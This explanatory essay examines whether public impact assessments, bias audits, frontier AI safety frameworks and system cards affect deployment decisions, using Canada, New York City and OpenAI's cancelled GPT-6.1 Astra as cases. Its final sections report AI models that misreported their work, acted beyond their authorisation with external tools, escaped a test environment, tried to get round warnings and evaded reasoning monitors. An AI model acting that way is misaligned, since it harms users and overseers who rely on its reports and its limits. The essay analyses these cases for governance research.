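Canada's federal departments must answer a long questionnaire about any automated system that makes or supports decisions about people, and employers in New York City must get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. These rules produce public documents, so researchers and government auditors can count how many organisations have published them, but it is much harder to find out whether an assessment changed what anyone did.

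### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. It applies to decisions that affect a person's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit or may enter the country. Before launching such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA).

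The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation in the current version of the assessment. Answers to the risk questions can score up to 169 points, of which 55 are for the data the system uses, 52 for its impact on people and the environment, and the rest for the project, the software and the type of decision. Answers to the mitigation questions can score up to 77 points, for measures such as consulting people and keeping an audit trail.

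If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. It then assigns the system one of four impact levels based on the score as a percentage of the maximum. The level determines many of the department's duties. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025.

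| Level | Risk score | Expert review | Notice to the public | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | The system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | A human | The department's deputy head |
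| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | A human | The Treasury Board |

A system that scores 90 risk points, or 53 percent, falls at Level III, so a human must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system falls to Level II. The software may then make decisions by itself, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the launch. The score can therefore directly change the terms of deployment. No score rules out a launch, but the decision on systems with the highest scores goes to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

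The official responsible for the programme that will use the system is normally also responsible for the assessment. The guide tells teams that don't know the answer to a question to pick the option with the lowest score, so a department can get a lower score on a risk question by knowing less about its own system.

Some systems are subject to few extra requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work gives it 30 risk points and places it at Level I. The department therefore did not have to get an expert review or give public notice, but it still had to meet requirements that apply at every level, such as testing for bias.

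### Completion and timing in Canada

Departments were slow to publish assessments. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reports that only two tools had gone through the process by the summer after the directive began to apply to new systems, or soon after, and that no others had by the time of the article. A later article, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, counted 18. In November 2025 the government released a register of over 400 AI systems in more than 40 institutions.

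The number of assessments divided by the number of systems is not a compliance rate, because many AI systems make no decisions about individuals and so need no assessment. For example, the immigration department said in its answer to a parliamentary question, IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), that it had published more AIAs than any other federal body and that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. The Immigration and Refugee Board, a separate tribunal, had completed none, but it also reported buying no AI services.

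The government itself has had trouble getting complete information. According to the OECD, officials assembled the register from existing sources, including published AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments submit signed reports confirming compliance and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The stated aim was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat could not verify it well before then.

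The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive was unclear about when departments had to release an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The directive also did not specify when expert reviews should happen or require departments to release information about them. A review completed after launch can lead to repairs but cannot influence the decision to launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in April 2023 required departments to publish both the AIA and the findings of the expert review before launch.

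Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again shortly before launch. Like a draft environmental impact statement, the first version could be compared with the second to show how the system had changed. But the guide asks departments to publish the second version as the final result. A department that drops a project after the first questionnaire never reaches that stage, so the public record is likely to omit the cases in which the assessment mattered most.

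The fourth review covered seven topics, including compliance, disability and the wording of questions, but not whether assessments had changed or stopped any system. It proposed listing uses of AI that the government considers unacceptable, such as inferring people's emotions. Banning these uses could stop a system regardless of its score.

CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing* (2026) reports the provincial auditor's finding that AI note-taking tools made things up when tested. The audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), includes the criteria for judging the companies that bid to supply the tools. A researcher could use those criteria and the dated test results to work out whether the errors affected which tools the province accepted, and on what terms.

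### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

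Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that the law does not require employers to fix or stop using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. City guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Lawmakers instead relied on publicity, expecting job seekers to avoid biased employers and employers to choose fairer tools to protect their reputations.

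The law also covers fewer tools than its name implies. It applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If two companies use identical software, only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

### The search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the required audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had posted both.

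Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Compliance with this part of the law could be anywhere from 5 percent, if all 267 used a covered tool, to 100 percent, if only those 14 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

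A missing audit can have very different implications for the law's influence:

| Why an outsider finds no audit | Has the employer complied? | Did the law change how it hires? |
|---|---|---|
| It has never used a covered tool | Yes | No |
| It uses a covered tool without an audit | No | No |
| It gave up the tool to avoid an audit | Yes | Yes |
| It gave up the tool after a bad audit | Yes | Yes |
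| It kept the tool and hid a bad audit | No | No |
| It posted the audit where few people would find it | Perhaps | Unknown |

One employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. This is a change in deployment, though the only evidence for it is the employer's word. The influence was anticipatory, because the employer was responding to the requirement and not to an audit result. Candidates may have been worse off if the human recruiters who took over were more biased than the software.

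Another employer had taken down its report before the study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The audit may have led the employer to stop using the tool, as its supporters wanted, or the employer may have kept the tool and hidden the evidence. It did not reply when the researchers asked.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial motive to withhold a bad audit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that uses the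 audit as evidence could cost far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection of all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. This is compatible with the more favourable earlier figure, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8. Many employers and vendors therefore do publish unfavourable numbers, so concealment cannot be universal.

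Some audits in the same collection could give an employer little information. In 83 percent of the collection's audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The law allowed test data when an employer lacked enough data from real use, and some audits used scores from a random-number generator. An audit based on random scores satisfies a demand for paperwork but contains no information about how the tool treats real applicants. One vendor made symbolic use of its audit when it wrote that the audit had ensured no bias influenced its screening, although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

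A missing audit report is ambiguous even when researchers follow the same employers over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have abandoned the tool, skipped the yearly audit or moved the page. Some organisations replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost to anyone who had not saved a copy.

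### The Comptroller's check on enforcement

A regulator with legal powers could ask employers directly what tools they use. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's system for enforcing its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to its public hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

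The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The gap between the two counts shows that the number of violations a regulator finds depends heavily on how carefully it looks.

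The city had taken the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers that had already posted audits, so the review provided no information about employers that had posted none. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly examined the employers most likely to be non-compliant. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints or to study why so few people complained.

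Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department's recent policy statement also warns companies about harmful uses of algorithms. In government, the city still relies on agencies to report their own AI tools, which a separate state audit criticised, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

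Non-compliance limits what any of these assessments can achieve and distorts research on their influence. A study of posted audits alone leaves out employers that ignored the law, which makes the law look more effective than it is. Leaving out employers that dropped a tool has the opposite effect. Researchers cannot tell which error is larger without a list of the tools employers used before and after the law took effect. The same problem would arise under a law on frontier developers that let each company decide whether its model was covered.

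### Who defines an impact and who can demand a response

Better enforcement would not solve every problem. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that people construct "impacts" in order to hold organisations to account. Someone has to decide which harms count, how to measure them and who has the authority to demand changes. If the organisation makes those choices, it will tend to pick measures that are convenient for it and don't reflect the harm people suffer.

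The audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 measure differences by sex and race but not by age or disability, so they do not record the harm to an applicant whom a tool rejects because of a disability. Applicants also have little power to demand a response, because they cannot sue under the law and it does not generally entitle them to have a person assess their application instead. In Canada's impact assessment, officials chose the questions and the points for each answer, and the risk score gives slightly more weight to data than to impact. A higher score brings extra duties for departments, a consequence that employers under Local Law 144 do not face.

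In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that requiring impact assessments serves two purposes. It makes companies deal with harms early, and it produces a record from which the public and policymakers can learn. He expects companies to interpret the requirement in ways that suit their own goals, much as they do with other regulation, so the first purpose may suffer. But he thinks the second can still justify the effort. Even if a company launches exactly what it had planned, regulators can examine its written account of what it tested and why it went ahead.

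New York's experience provides some support for this reply. Because companies had posted their audits, the Comptroller's staff could find faults that the city had missed. Gerchick and colleagues used the same documents to recommend a central public archive and a standard format for future laws. Neither result depended on an employer changing a tool. However, people can learn from a record only if it is reasonably accurate and somebody keeps it, and they would learn very little about hiring from an audit based on random numbers.

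The audit record may also matter in court. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to say expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if they are unintended. An employer that keeps using a tool after a bad audit now runs a clearer legal risk, which gives it a reason to replace the tool but also to hide the audit. Connecticut's new law, in force from October 2027, instead requires notices rather than bias audits, but it allows evidence of anti-bias testing to be considered in discrimination claims, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers there could have a reason to test their tools and keep the results, because they might help in their defence.

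## What published AI safety reports and frameworks show

AI developers started publishing their safety frameworks voluntarily, unlike New York employers, who post bias audits because a law requires it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Outsiders rely mostly on these frameworks and on system cards to judge whether test results affect releases.

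### From threshold to decision-maker

A typical framework links each capability threshold to a test, a set of required safeguards and a named decision-maker. If the framework defined all of these precisely, an outsider who knew the test result could predict the decision.

One threshold in Amazon's 2025 framework concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving "material uplift", beyond other publicly available research or tools, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

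| Step | What Amazon commits to | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Compare the model with a written description of the capability | How much help is "material" |
| Evaluation | Test the model's maximum capability before deployment | Which tests to run, and what to conclude if they disagree |
| Report | Tell senior leadership about any evaluation that exceeds the threshold | Whether a borderline result exceeds it |
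| Safeguards | Apply safeguards and then test them | Which safeguards are "appropriate" |
| Go/no-go decision | Have senior leadership review the safeguard tests | How much weight the tests carry |

Suppose non-experts complete 30 percent of the steps in a laboratory protocol with the model's help and 20 percent with web search alone. Amazon's framework sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether this 10-point gap is material. If the testers decide that it isn't, staff still review the result during the launch process, but nobody has to report it to senior leadership or add safeguards because of it.

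If the testers decide the gap is material, their report goes to Amazon's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice president of the team that developed the model. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment and review the safeguard tests "as part of a go/no-go decision". The framework rules out a public release above the threshold without appropriate safeguards, but Amazon's own leaders judge what is appropriate. The framework has no separate go/no-go review for use by Amazon's staff.

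Other companies give the final decision to different people, according to the clauses quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership can decide without the group, but the board can reverse the decision. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Google DeepMind once named three councils that might review its decisions, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to the "appropriate governance function".

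A few rules leave less room for judgement. METR quotes xAI's deployment criteria, which require a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone can compare a published score with these limits, but a precise limit may still be lax. The second would allow a model that is dishonest in 49 percent of cases.

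Some frameworks also make the decision depend on competitors. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deploying a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Under such a rule, a developer could withhold a model in March because of a test result, then release it in June with the same result if a rival launched an equally dangerous model in May. Readers therefore could not predict the decision from the developer's own test results alone.

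Companies also revise these rules, and a revision can be stricter in some ways and looser in others. In its earlier framework, Meta applied the critical threshold to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and promised to stop development if it could not reduce the risk. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the threshold applies to a model that would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, so more models should meet it. But Meta replaced the promise to stop development with a promise only to carry out the measures listed in a table, so what happens when a model meets the threshold depends on what the table requires.

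### How firmly frameworks bind

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The median overall score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, whose framework has since changed. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

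The criteria closest to the deployment decision had very different results:

| What the framework should contain | How the twelve companies scored |
|---|---|
| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | Ten scored 50 percent or more |
| A commitment to halt development if safeguards are inadequate | Four scored 50 percent, the rest 25 percent or less |
| Internal audit of risk management | Seven scored zero |
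| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10 percent |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All scored zero |

Companies describe fairly well how they make deployment decisions, but they make few commitments that would constrain those decisions. They often disclose which executives will meet, but no framework specifies how often a jailbreak would have to succeed before those executives refused to launch.

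METR's comparison looks more favourable, because it found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. METR recorded whether a framework had such a clause, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored how clear and binding it was. NVIDIA's reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" therefore counts in METR's total, but Stelling and colleagues scored it at no more than 25 percent.

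The scores are low partly because the study measured the frameworks against practices that older industries took decades to develop. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI, which ran the study, had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The ranking also depends on which evidence is counted. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers practices outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

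The main limitation is that Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so a company that ignored its own detailed framework would score well, while a cautious company with a brief one would score badly. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (another name for a system card), even though xAI's framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

### Which tests developers report

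System cards are closer to practice because they describe completed tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies partly on these tests in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which it publishes about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond to the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

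The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in that edition, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with a range of external testers. The grade is based on testing, so a company could earn a high one and still release every model as planned.

For its previous edition, in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed the dangerous-capability and behaviour tests that eight companies had disclosed for one leading model each. It also noted whether the final tests used the released version.

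| Company and model | Biology or chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Deception and related behaviour | Final tests on the released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | None listed | Yes | Yes |
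| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes, without details | Yes | None listed | None listed | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | Not stated |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | Not stated |

Three of the eight companies disclosed no test in any of these areas. They may have run tests privately, but their reports give readers no results to connect with a decision. One good answer can also mean little on its own. Z.ai's row, for example, shows that the company tested the released version but identifies no dangerous-capability test.

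Reporting is also sparse on subjects other than catastrophic risk. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant nothing on the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result.

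Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They scored every developer's report on all seven topics, but they searched for outside studies topic by topic, so a paper on bias was included because it covered bias. The comparison over time avoids this problem. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models released in the third quarter of 2025.

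Developers evidently knew how to report their environmental impact but stopped. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Another said that companies often run social impact evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are compulsory. A missing result can therefore mean that a developer didn't run the evaluation, or that it ran one and withheld the result because it looked bad.

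### Results before and after safeguards

Even a published result can be hard to connect with a decision if it covers the model only before or only after safeguards are added. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results for the same model with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards indicate what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections, while results with them indicate how well those protections work in the product.

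Bowen and colleagues reviewed reports from six developers and found that only OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave detailed results from both before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic reported on versions of its models that rarely refused requests, and Google reported on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on. Meta published a single sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1 and did not make clear which version it had tested.

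They also tested four models from 2024 themselves. To estimate how much dangerous knowledge the models had, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then turned some of the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
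|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 were about equally capable in chemistry, so a report on capability alone would have made them look equally dangerous. The right decision also depended on what level of accuracy the developer considered too high, which no test could determine. If the limit is 60 percent, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 may be safe enough to offer online. If the limit is 80 percent, all four models might be acceptable.

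These figures are only illustrative. With 39 requests, one answer changes the compliance rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards. Publishing both results would show what the safeguards achieved, but not whether testing influenced the decision to add them. The developer might have planned them before anyone ran a test.

### What a system card could reveal

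A card that dated both the tests and the launch decision would help to answer that question, because readers could apply a hoop test by checking whether the tests came first. The same reasoning applies to internal deployment. If outside testers finish in April but most of a company's engineers have been using the model since February, the tests came too late to influence the decision to give the engineers access, even if the card appears before the public launch.

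Some frameworks cover the earlier decision to use a model internally. Once a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research, the company must review the model's safety case before any large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's framework covers AI agents for internal use if they substantially advance what AI can do. Readers cannot check whether these reviews happened in time if a card gives only the public release date.

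Testing the final version of a model best shows what customers receive, but testing an early version is more likely to change the model because engineers still have time to retrain it. A card that covers only the final version would therefore leave out the results most likely to have had an effect.

It would also help to know what rule the company had set before it saw the results, and which results broke it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an example from Google DeepMind, which sets early-warning levels below its main thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks but not the main threshold. The company responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards faster.

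This is some of the best published evidence that a result changed what a developer did, because the company set the warning level in advance and disclosed that the model had crossed it. However, this is the company's own account, and readers can't tell how much faster the safeguards arrived without seeing the earlier schedule. The company also did not withhold the model in response.

System cards usually leave out how the company reached its decision. They seldom list the options executives considered, who objected and why, or what result would have stopped the release. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a restriction was a concession to the safety team or part of the original plan, or whether the decision was unanimous or the chief executive overruled the people who ran the tests.

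Companies differ in what they commit to publish. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a model, but this need not include anything about the decision to launch. OpenAI goes further and commits, for major deployments, to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context. A company can meet that commitment with a few sentences written after the decision.

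### California's law and the European code

Legislators have begun to rely on these voluntary documents. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. METR quotes the clause on deployment, which requires developers to describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer can satisfy this clause by describing its general procedure, without explaining any particular release.

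Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could more easily show that a company had broken a promise to test every three months than that its safeguards were not "appropriate". The penalty may therefore make companies keep their promises but also encourage them to write vaguer ones.

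The European Union published the final version of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and define measurable levels of risk. They may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable.

However, each signatory sets those levels itself. An earlier draft of the Code, quoted by Bowen and colleagues, also called for a report comparing a model's risk with and without safeguards. A regulator could use such a report to see how much the outcome depends on the safeguards, even if the public never saw it.

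In mid-2026, companies were still adapting to the American and European rules. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Over the same period, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, reviewers for the institute's index found that four of the five companies (all except xAI) had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

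### Why publication cannot settle the question

A system card that reports a dangerous result and then a new filter does not prove that the result led to the filter, because the company may have already planned to add it. A developer that publishes nothing may have run no tests, or it may have retrained a model because of test results and kept the details from competitors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have stronger practices than it discloses. Lawyers may also have advised the company not to publish, since a published warning could later be used as evidence against it.

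System cards are also a biased sample of models, because developers usually write them for models they are about to release. A company that abandons a model after a bad result often has no product to document, just as a Canadian department that drops a system never publishes its final assessment. Even if tests had stopped half of all models in development, someone who read every card might find only approvals.

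In a detailed card, the company at least makes claims that someone can check later. If the card gives the date of a failed test, the version that failed and the safeguard that followed, an investigator with access to internal messages can look for what executives were planning just before they got the result.

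## Releases that were held back, limited or changed

System cards rarely cover models that a company holds back, so evidence about decisions not to release comes mainly from company statements and news reports. Several such decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic became public in 2025 and 2026. In nearly every case, the company that made the decision is also the source of the claim that a test result caused it. Some of these claims are more credible because, for instance, the company missed a launch date it had set or released a similar model in the same week.

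### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra to replace GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model in September 2026. The new version wrote better and could finish harder tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects in internal tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to external tools and services when that might be unsafe. For example, a user who asked such a model to speed up a web page might later find that it had also changed the settings of a shared server and left this out of its summary.

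On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which makes Jain's account more credible, because training a model to persist could plausibly also make it overstep.

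Jain's statement, however, includes no scores and no pass mark. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by the two problems. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, added that the information released didn't indicate how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI did have a procedure for stopping a model on such grounds. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that comes before internal use. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the bar for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra before the results came in.

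Public pressure is the main rival explanation for the cancellation. Over the summer, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from that incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It also disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two federal agencies' websites. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. A Senate subcommittee was to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI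 cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*.

A company in this position had good reason to be seen acting cautiously. OpenAI said the cancellation and the training pause were separate, but both followed the same series of incidents.

OpenAI's treatment of a second model is some evidence that pressure was not the whole explanation. Just after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, the new version of its cheaper model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives safety results for Sol and for the Astra model that was already on sale.

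| Test (lower is safer) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

Both GPT-6.1 models faced the same political climate. OpenAI released the one that was safer than its predecessor and held back the one that was less safe, as we would expect if test results influenced the decisions. But the comparison covers only two models, and they differed in other ways. Misbehavior would have drawn more attention in a flagship than in a cheap model, so a company worried only about publicity might have made the same choice.

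OpenAI seems to have decided what to release partly by comparing each model with its own predecessor, and not only with a fixed limit. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both tests, and OpenAI had been selling GPT-6 Sol even though it tried to get round warnings in 64.4 percent of cases. Comparing models with their predecessors prevents them from getting worse, but it lets a company release a risky model if the previous one was just as risky.

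GPT-6.1 Sol also made it easier to hold Astra back. OpenAI presented Sol as close to GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and scientific research, at about a fifth of the price, so customers who were expecting an upgrade still got one. However, Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic over the cancellation, and that losing a model the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference would hurt.

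Jackson also addresses the suspicion that OpenAI was trying to excite investors by making its technology sound dangerous. He answers that many people in AI sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The point about investors is stronger, because staff can be sincere about the risks while executives act for other reasons.

Public pressure and the test results probably both contributed. In the terms of the worked example, the loss from an unsafe release had risen, because after a summer of incidents OpenAI could expect another overreaching agent to do it more harm than a year earlier. Sol had also reduced the loss from waiting. A bad result that OpenAI might once have tolerated could now stop a launch. The tests would still have made a difference, since without them the company would have had no particular reason to think GPT-6.1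 Astra was worse than the model it was already selling.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The cancellation therefore amounted to a delay of several weeks for customers.

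It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra was free of both faults. OpenAI's system card, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That is close to one of the reasons Jain gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

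OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently. Failing to mention an obstacle is arguably less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have done so less often than its cancelled predecessor. The company had also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing, so it may have judged that the same fault now carried less risk.

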